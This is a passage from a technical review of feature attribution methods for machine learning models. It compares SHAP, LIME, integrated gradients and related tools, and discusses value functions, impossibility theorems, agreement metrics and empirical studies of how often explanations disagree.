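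Neither answer is clearly wrong. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists properties that an attribution might satisfy, and two of them distinguish the methods. One is *proportionality*, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients satisfies this with attributions of 16 and 48, but the Shapley values, 19 and 45, do not.

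*Demand monotonicity* requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's attribution never falls either. Integrated gradients violates this for $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$ with a zero baseline. When $x_1$ rises from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ stays at 1, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the integrated gradients attribution for $x_1$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The Shapley value for $x_1$ rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

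Integrated gradients and Shapley values both come with theorems that they are the only methods to satisfy certain axioms, and users sometimes treat these theorems as proof of correctness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients from axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) describe this history in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and supply four new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. For Shapley values, the uniqueness theorem applies once someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have used many different value functions, with very different results, and conclude that uniqueness means little in practice.

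### Two meanings of an absent feature

Most of the argument over value functions concerns correlated features. For a set *S* of known features, the two main candidates are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

The *interventional* value function averages over background data and ignores any connection between the known and unknown features. The *conditional* one averages over people who share the applicant's known values, so the unknown features take values that plausibly go with the known ones. Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".

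As an extreme example, suppose the model is $f=x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model never uses. Both features have a mean of 0, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Only the third row differs. If $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ must be 1 too, so the conditional value is already 1. Under the interventional version, $x_2$ has no effect on the output, so its attribution is 0. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) also gives (1, 0), since the model's slope for $x_2$ is zero everywhere.

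Weaker correlations shift the attributions less. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features with mean zero. The interventional Shapley values are (1, 2, 3) whatever the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of ρ and $x_1$ is independent, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. A correlation of 0.8 gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ nearly equal values of 2.4 and 2.6.

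KernelExplainer uses the interventional version with background rows, and Captum's Shapley methods use it with baselines. TreeExplainer can also run a "path-dependent" calculation, which estimates conditional averages from the training rows that went down each branch of a tree, but this is a poor substitute for the conditional version. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared all three on a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, and the path-dependent values roughly tracked the interventional ones.

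### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one in principle. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Debt and credit history may share causes in the real world, but the inputs are the only causes of the program's output, and an analyst can set each one independently. Finding an input's effect therefore means changing it while leaving the others alone, which is what the interventional calculation does.

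The original SHAP paper defined Shapley values with conditional expectations and used the interventional version as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct definition. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by bringing it closer to the conditional one.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real model. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three. The conditional method gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

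Conditional Shapley values are also hard to compute. If each of an applicant's feature values is unique in the training data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that applicant. Whichever feature comes first then receives the entire difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, so every feature ends up with the same Shapley value. Averaging over similar rows avoids this, but the answer then depends on how similar the rows have to be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to estimate conditional expectations as a disadvantage of this approach.

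Critics object to the interventional version because it runs the model on impossible inputs. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) aim to estimate the conditional version instead. They show that assuming independent features can give estimates far from the conditional values, even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP to handle dependent features. Frye and colleagues add that a neural network was not trained on unrealistic combinations of feature values, so its outputs for them may be erratic.

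Frye and colleagues built a test in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. Each row had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest model detected the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if it gave those five features the largest attributions. With the interventional version, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional version was wrong far less often.

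The errors came from the replacement values. Filling in absent features from random rows mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers. But the forest does give those mixtures high scores, and the "correct" answer in this test describes how the data arose, not how the forest computes its score. The test therefore supports conditional values for explaining why a row is unusual, but it is weaker evidence about which version better describes the forest.

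In a second experiment, on fairness, the same group trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it to stop depending on the column for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional attribution for sex fell to zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both networks. Zero is the right answer to whether the second network depends on the column, but it would mislead someone asking whether the network's predictions still carry information about sex.

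Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose, because interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". To test which values are better for being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on loan records and replaced each applicant's features with their averages, one at a time, in the order given by the attributions. The interventional order reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster than the conditional order. This was nearly inevitable, because in a model with linear log-odds, a feature's interventional attribution equals the change in log-odds from replacing that feature with its average.

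For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and found that conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values. However, interventional values worked about as well when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

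In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on why the features are correlated. The causal values equal the interventional values if the features share a common cause, and the conditional values if the features influence each other in a cycle. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

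For comparing libraries on one model, the interventional version is the more natural common standard because the model is what the analyst wants to explain. It also matches what most of the libraries' methods compute. It can still produce impossible inputs, so it helps to check how unrealistic some of the mixed rows are.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a single account of eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. Each one fits a simple model *g* to the complex model *f* over altered versions of the input $x_0$:

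$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\;\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here ξ is a random alteration, the distribution *Z* defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between the two models. The eight methods all use a linear *g*, whose coefficients are the attribution, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
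| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | Input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled down towards zero | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Whole input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation | Input with some features set to zero | Outputs |

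The product model shows why the neighbourhood matters. At (2, 3), the gradient gives the approximation $6+3(x_1-2)+2(x_2-3)$. It predicts 6.3 at (2.1, 3), which is correct, but −6 at (0, 0), where the true output is 0. The Shapley values from a zero baseline give an approximation that adds 3 for each feature present. It is correct when both features are present or both are absent, but when only one is present, it predicts 3 and the true output is 0.

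Han and colleagues prove a general version, the "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best possible *g*. That worst-case error is zero for a linear model, so one explanation can be right everywhere. If the model is curved, there is no point looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

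A test of this account used Captum's implementations on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. Across 100 inputs, gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. LIME, KernelSHAP, ablation, integrated gradients and gradient × input formed a second cluster. The clusters differ partly in units, because only the second cluster's scores include multiplication by the input.

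The same issue affects their advice for continuous data, which is to use methods that recover a linear model's weights, such as gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. This suits users who want rates of change, but not those who want to know how much each feature contributed to the score.

The account does not cover DeepLIFT, and the table assumes that absent features become zero, which fits Captum's defaults better than the lime package's quartile bins.

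### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, trace many disagreements to five choices, which methods often make without the user noticing.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model outputs when some features are absent | SHAP's explainers |
| Reference | Which input or distribution to compare with | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
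| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as local | LIME, ablation |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through a network's layers | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |

In the product example only the reference changed, and in the copied-feature example only the value function changed. A different conservation rule can also change the total of the attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a network, distributes the whole output among the features, while DeepLIFT distributes the difference between the output and the baseline output. If the output is 6 and the baseline output is 1, the attributions add up to 6 under layer-wise relevance propagation and 5 under DeepLIFT.

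The five choices leave out some things that can reverse a ranking, such as the choice between probability and log-odds and the penalty in LIME's regression. Sarpong and Commey also hold that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for a user with no particular purpose. But if the bank wants to know how the model's output would change if the applicant's debt fell by a tenth, some explanations will predict the change better than others, and the bank can check by running the model.

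### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study this kind of question. They take a fixed, already trained model and ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how the output responds to changes in one feature near the input. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness and *linearity*. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
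- The baseline or background data includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, the class contains a model with any given combination of attribution and local behaviour. For example, two models can each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is $f(x)=x$. The second rises with a slope of 3 until x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. Raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output but decreases the second's.

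A user who has only the attribution can't tell these two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that relies on the attribution alone:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rate at which the test keeps its starting hypothesis, such as "the output rises with debt", when that hypothesis is true. Sensitivity is the rate at which it rejects the hypothesis when it is false. Both are worst-case rates over all the models in the class. They add up to at most 1, and a coin flip also reaches 1, so no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

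The theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. It is easy to misquote. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

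Because a worst-case result doesn't show how ordinary networks behave, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. One task was to predict from the attribution whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, within 10% of the feature's range. Another was to find the features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case.

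Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, though all methods were near chance on images. The LIME result may not carry over to the lime package's default settings, which don't keep samples close to the input as these experiments did. The experiments are good evidence against reading a positive SHAP value as "more of this feature would raise the output", but they don't show that SHAP wrongly divided the output's difference from the background among the features.

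For very small changes to the inputs, the gradient gives the effect on the model's output by definition. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. For a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a group of ten features matters, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, but checking one feature for one applicant takes little computation.

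Knowing something about the model also helps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. Common explanations are uninformative if the user assumes little about the model, but they become informative if the user knows that it is simple or robust. In the one-feature example, suppose the user knows that the output moves in only one direction as the feature rises. That rules out the second model, and the positive attribution then shows that the output rises with the feature.

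Correlated features can also be explained as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it also gives a positive result for grouped attributions. Grouping removes the disagreement in the copied-feature example, because the pair gets a total of 1 under both value functions. In general, the two versions give the same group attributions if the groups are independent of one another, even when features within a group are correlated.

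### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, prove a different kind of impossibility. It concerns overall feature rankings, such as those based on average absolute SHAP values, across models that the same training procedure could produce with different random seeds. They want a ranking with three properties, and their terms have special meanings:

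- *Faithful* means that the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It does not test whether those attributions describe the model accurately.
- *Stable* means that the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- *Complete* means that the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total.

The proof's only assumption is the *Rashomon property*, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. A stable and complete ranking must place the same feature higher for every model, so it contradicts the attributions of at least one model. The proof was checked in Lean, a computer proof system.

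The result's importance depends on how often its assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also show that the assumption must hold if training is random and treats the correlated features alike, in which case either of two features is equally likely to rank higher. In their simulations, the rankings of correlated pairs reversed less often, in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models.

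The theorem doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the training procedure has a built-in preference between the features. Otherwise, one of the three properties must be given up. The authors prefer to give up completeness by averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting a tie where two features can't be separated. In their simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the reversal rate to between 3% and 4%. Conditional Shapley values don't help when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

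The theorem does not apply when an analyst compares SHAP and Captum on one trained network, because there is only one model to match. Retraining therefore cannot explain a disagreement between the two libraries. It becomes relevant if the analyst also claims that debt is the most important feature for this kind of model in general.

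## Experiments that compare explanations of one model

Two exact explanations of the same small hand-made model can differ. To measure how much explanations of trained models differ, researchers need a way to score how closely two lists of numbers match. Krishna, Han and colleagues drew on interviews with data scientists to propose six such scores, and used them to compare six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024).

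### Six measures of agreement

Four of the measures use only the top-k features, ranked by absolute size. *Feature agreement* is the share of top-k features that two explanations have in common. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of top-k features in explanation A, it equals

$$\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

*Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both explanations. *Sign agreement* counts it only if it has the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* requires both.

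The other two measures work on any set of features the user chooses, including all of them. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For *d* features without ties, where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks, it is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

*Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

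Suppose the bank's model has five features, and two methods explain the same prediction:

| Feature | Explanation A | Rank in A | Explanation B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | 1 | +0.22 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.20 | 2 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Age | +0.10 | 3 | +0.04 | 4 |
| Tenure | +0.05 | 4 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Region | −0.01 | 5 | +0.01 | 5 |

For k = 3, the two lists share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Both features have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Neither has the same rank, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0. Over all five features, four ranks differ by one, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs change order (income with debt, and age with tenure), so pairwise rank agreement is also 0.8.

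An analyst could therefore describe the same two explanations as a complete mismatch or a close match, depending on the measure they choose. At k = 3, no measure reflects the opposite signs for tenure, because tenure is not in A's top three. At k = 5, sign agreement falls to 3/5, while feature agreement rises to 1, its value whenever k covers every feature.

The rank correlation also depends on whether features are ranked by absolute or signed attributions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which proposes training models for agreement between explanations, restates these measures using absolute values to rank features. If an analyst passes the signed attributions to a standard Spearman function instead, debt ranks last in both lists and the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

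Rank agreement gives no credit for ranks that are close but not equal. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit for them, which raises the example's score from 0 to 0.44. *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications* (Mitra and Gilpin, 2023) gives more weight to differences near the top of the list. Its score can depend on which explanation is used as the reference. If one method orders three features a, b, c and the other orders them b, c, a, the score is 0.22 with the first method as the reference and 0 with the second.

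Mitra and Gilpin used their score to compare SHAP with LIME on 64 models. Average agreement differed between regression and classification. Their list of models includes "dummy" models that ignore the inputs. No feature affects the output of such a model, so any ranking of its features is arbitrary.

### Agreement by chance

Two lists can overlap even if neither describes the model. If two top-five lists are drawn at random from seven features, each feature in one has a 5/7 chance of being in the other, so the lists share 71% of their features on average. Any two top-five lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6.

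Between random rankings, feature agreement averages *k*/*d* and rank agreement averages 1/*d*. If the signs are also random, with positive and negative equally likely, the signed version of each measure averages half as much.

| Measure | Top 3 of 5 | Top 5 of 7 | Top 11 of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Sign agreement | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
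| Signed rank agreement | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bank example's feature agreement of 2/3 is barely above its chance level of 0.60, and 70% of random pairs would score at least as high. One way to correct for this is to rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$\frac{\text{feature agreement}-k/d}{1-k/d}$$

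This gives 0.17 for the example. When the two lists have equal length, the formula matches standard Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses Fleiss' kappa to compare the top SHAP features of different models.

Two methods that both query the model can easily agree more than chance would predict. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare repeated SHAP runs against a stricter baseline. They generate random variations of a shared ranking and measure the average distance between them. That distance depends on how much variation they allow, so they try a range of settings and use the smallest average as the threshold for disagreement.

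### Six methods on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on four kinds of data.

| Data | What the model predicts | Models | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features | Whether a commercial algorithm rates a defendant as high or low risk | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,198 |
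| German Credit, 20 features | Whether a loan applicant is high or low risk | The same four types | 200 |
| AG News sentences | Which of four news topics a sentence belongs to | LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | Which of 1,000 objects a photograph shows | ResNet-18, an image network | 1,449 |

The researchers used only LIME and KernelSHAP on the tree models, because the gradient methods can't explain them. For sampling-based methods, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, which took 2,000 samples for the tabular data. Sampling error therefore probably accounts for little of the disagreement on the tabular data.

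In the study, a disagreement counted as non-trivial if rank correlation was below 0.50 or any other measure was below 0.75. For the top five of the seven COMPAS features, feature agreement on one prediction can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. About 52% of random pairs of explanations would score 0.8 or more, above the 0.75 threshold, so feature agreement is almost useless in this setting.

Rank correlation is better evidence. On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The count of pairs doesn't show how often this happened.

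Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Han and colleagues found the same split in their life-expectancy experiment. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from comparing rates of change with rates multiplied by feature values, which have different units.

Disagreement was at least as strong on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it may increase with the model's complexity, but it persists even on a linear model because the explanations still use different units.

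Rank agreement fell as k increased. Random rankings average 1/*d* at every k, so the fall means the methods agreed more at the top of the list than further down. This is mildly reassuring for users who read only the first one or two features.

Agreement was sometimes lower on German Credit than on COMPAS. This is partly expected, because chance rank agreement is 0.14 with COMPAS's seven features and 0.05 with German Credit's 20. The German Credit neural network was also weak. Its accuracy was 64%, while labelling every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. On two further datasets with up to 128 features, the researchers saw no drastic change in overall disagreement, but LIME and KernelSHAP had much lower rank correlations with the other methods on the larger one.

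On text, most pairs of methods had rank agreement and signed rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. These scores are low, though chance rank agreement is only 0.02 for sentences of about 44 words. Gradients and gradient × input agreed with each other more than most pairs did, with feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

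With text, the analyst also has to choose how to combine the gradient methods' attributions into one score per word. The LSTM represents each word by 300 numbers, so these methods produce 300 attributions per word. Adding them up can rank the words differently from taking their overall size.

LIME and KernelSHAP came close to agreeing on images:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP on image regions |
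|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

Here both methods used the same features, which were regions from existing outlines of the objects. PASCAL VOC photographs usually contain only a few outlined objects, so there were probably few regions to rank. Five regions, for example, have only 32 on-off combinations, and both methods used 100 altered images. With so few combinations, two regressions on similar data are likely to give similar results.

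The gradient methods attributed the prediction to single pixels, and their rankings had almost nothing in common. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image features could explain the contrast with LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions. That is plausible, since two maps can highlight the same object and still order its thousands of pixels differently. But the region and pixel comparisons also used different methods. Adding up each gradient method's pixel attributions within the same regions, then comparing the totals, would show whether feature size or the choice of methods explains the contrast.

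Sarpong and Commey cite this study for a median rank correlation below 0.5 across its methods and tasks. That median does not appear in the text of the journal version, which uses 0.50 as the threshold for non-trivial disagreement. Its results range from 0.001 to 0.90, depending on the data and the pair of methods.

Krishna and colleagues measured how common disagreement is and left its causes to later work. Their description of the set-up doesn't specify the baseline or whether the methods explained probabilities or raw scores. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents an R package, notes that attribution methods for classifiers typically explain the raw score, before its final conversion to a probability. The lime package instead explains the probability.

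Explaining a model's probability instead of its log-odds can change how some methods rank features. In a two-class model with probability *p*, the switch doesn't change the ranking from plain gradients, because it multiplies every gradient by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*). Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP can rank features differently because they combine results from several inputs with different probabilities.

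*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations can disagree only if they describe the same kind of behaviour and the same kind of influence, such as the influence of single features on one prediction. They must also differ in how they fill in absent features or treat interactions. Comparing plain gradients with KernelSHAP mixes these causes of disagreement with others.

### Shapley calculations on molecules

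In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested whether comparing only Shapley methods removes most of these problems. They used models that predict whether a chemical compound is active against a protein. The tests covered ten proteins, and 2,048 yes-or-no features recorded each compound's chemical substructures. The models were very accurate. They explained each model with KernelSHAP and a Shapley method specific to the model type.

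For random forests, KernelSHAP's values had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with those from TreeSHAP, the method inside SHAP's TreeExplainer. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the attributions, not just their order. KernelSHAP's values agreed little with DeepSHAP's on neural networks. They also agreed little with those from SVERAD and SVETA, which calculate exact Shapley values for two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each new compound with examples from the training data.

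KernelSHAP's attributions for different models looked more like each other than like other methods' attributions for the same model. Its values for the two kinds of SVM correlated at 0.94, and its values for the neural networks correlated with those for the SVMs at 0.74 and 0.76. An analyst who saw only these results could conclude that the models use the same features, although SVERAD and SVETA explain the two SVMs differently.

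For one kind of SVM, the methods even disagreed on the direction of some features' effects. KernelSHAP's values implied that the substructures missing from an inactive compound helped the model classify it correctly, while SVETA's implied that they pushed the model towards the wrong answer. KernelSHAP also concentrated its attributions more, placing 90% of the total absolute attribution on less than 20% of the features, while SVETA spread the same share over nearly 60%.

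Lamens and Bajorath suggest that KernelSHAP's random sampling and incomplete convergence may have caused the differences. With 2,048 features, SHAP evaluates 6,144 coalitions by default, or three per feature. If they used that default, large errors would not be surprising. Yet KernelSHAP came close to TreeSHAP's exact values on the random forests, where both methods concentrated the attributions on at most 10% of the features. Sampling may work better when a model relies on few features.

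The SVM comparisons also changed other settings, because SVERAD and SVETA explain a log-odds score and calculate Shapley values directly from the SVM's similarity function, without filling in absent features from background data. The random forest comparison is the best controlled of the four, because both methods calculate interventional Shapley values from background data, and it is the only one with close agreement. The study therefore shows that calling two sets of attributions "Shapley values" is not enough to make them comparable, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are inherently inconsistent.

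### SHAP and LIME on one frozen forest

A more recent paper, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), aligned more of the settings. It compared the SHAP and LIME packages on one random forest that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. Both packages explained the same probability and received the same 12 columns, with one-hot encoding done inside the model. Patel also turned off SHAP's feature selection and LIME's quartile bins.

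Two differences remained. SHAP filled in absent features from 40 training rows, while LIME drew its artificial rows from statistics of the whole training set. SHAP's values were in units of probability, while LIME's coefficients were slopes per standard deviation of each feature.

Patel then changed only the age input, rounding each person's age to the midpoint of an age range before it reached the forest. The coarsest version had three ranges of equal width, so everyone under 41.3 became 29.2. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the 120 people Patel studied. Age's share of the total absolute attribution typically shifted by 5.2 percentage points in SHAP and 1.2 in LIME. Across six versions of the rounding, the typical shift was 3 to 14 times larger in SHAP than in LIME, and most of LIME's shifts were no larger than its variation between repeated runs.

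Completeness may explain part of the gap, because any change in the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction must change at least one feature's SHAP attribution. In LIME, the surrogate's intercept can absorb the change instead. The size of the shift in the age attribution correlated with the size of the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME.

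The packages also process the rounded ages differently. Patel proves that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same values as if the ages of the person and the background rows had been rounded from the start. LIME instead fits a straight line to the model's outputs using the original ages. Because the model now responds to age in steps, this line can smooth the steps away. Patel's experiment can't separate this explanation from the first one.

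Measuring only feature agreement would not have revealed the effect, because the top three features before and after rounding typically overlapped 100% in both packages. A bank that shows applicants only the top three factors would see no problem, but its figures would change noticeably if it also reported how much age contributed.

Two other studies compare methods on a wider range of data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores explanations from LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, but does not measure whether they match. *XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME in case studies that include German Credit. The methods gave coherent patterns for features such as loan duration and credit amount, but did not always give the same direction or size of effect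 for the same range of values.

*XALIGN* treats agreement between explanations as a practical sign that they are robust. Agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence of robustness, because the two methods can be different ways of calculating the same quantity. If both use the same background data, their agreement mainly confirms the calculation and is little evidence that the background data was a sensible choice.

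### SHAP on an explainable boosting machine

InterpretML's EBM allows a stricter comparison, because the contributions it reports are the exact terms it adds to compute its score. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) compares these contributions with KernelSHAP's values for an EBM without pairwise interaction terms. The two sets of values matched, as the EBM's additive form implies, both for the contribution of individual drivers' ages and for the overall importance of each feature.

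SHAP values differ from an EBM's own feature contributions when the EBM includes pair terms. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies SHAP to an EBM that predicts where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The SHAP value for each feature combined the feature's own contribution with its share of the pair terms, which the EBM lists separately.

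Suppose a pair term adds 0.4 to an applicant's score but adds nothing if either feature takes its background value. SHAP splits the 0.4 equally between the two features, while the EBM shows it as one joint contribution. A feature can therefore rank higher in SHAP than in the EBM's list of single-feature contributions, although both describe the same model correctly.

### Differences between methods and between libraries

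These results don't show how often SHAP, LIME, Captum and InterpretML disagree in general. Krishna and colleagues compared methods, but their paper doesn't name the software that ran them. Patel compared two packages, but each ran a different method, so the results combine the effects of package and method. The tangermeme test on DNA models came closer to isolating the effect of the software, because two libraries ran the same method with the same reference sequences. Their attributions matched.

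| Comparison | Explained output | Replacement values | Features and units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, tables and text | Not stated | Not stated | Same columns or words, but rates of change mixed with multiplied values |
| Krishna and colleagues, LIME and KernelSHAP on images | Not stated | Not stated | Same image regions |
| Lamens and Bajorath, random forests | Apparently the same | Background data for both | Same substructures |
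| Lamens and Bajorath, SVMs | Log-odds for SVERAD and SVETA | Background data for KernelSHAP only | Same substructures |
| Patel | Same probability | 40 rows for SHAP, training statistics for LIME | Same 12 columns, different units |
| tangermeme and Captum | Same | Same 20 references | Same DNA letters |

Separating the effect of the library from the effect of the method takes at least four explanations of one PyTorch network: KernelSHAP from SHAP and from Captum, and LIME from the lime package and from Captum. Comparing the two KernelSHAP results measures the effect of the library, and comparing Captum's KernelSHAP with Captum's LIME measures the effect of the method. With default settings, the first comparison would mostly reflect the different numbers of coalitions the two libraries use. The analyst therefore has to run all four explanations again with aligned settings. Any remaining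 library effect would point to a difference in the code or to sampling error.

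## Repeated runs and small changes to the input

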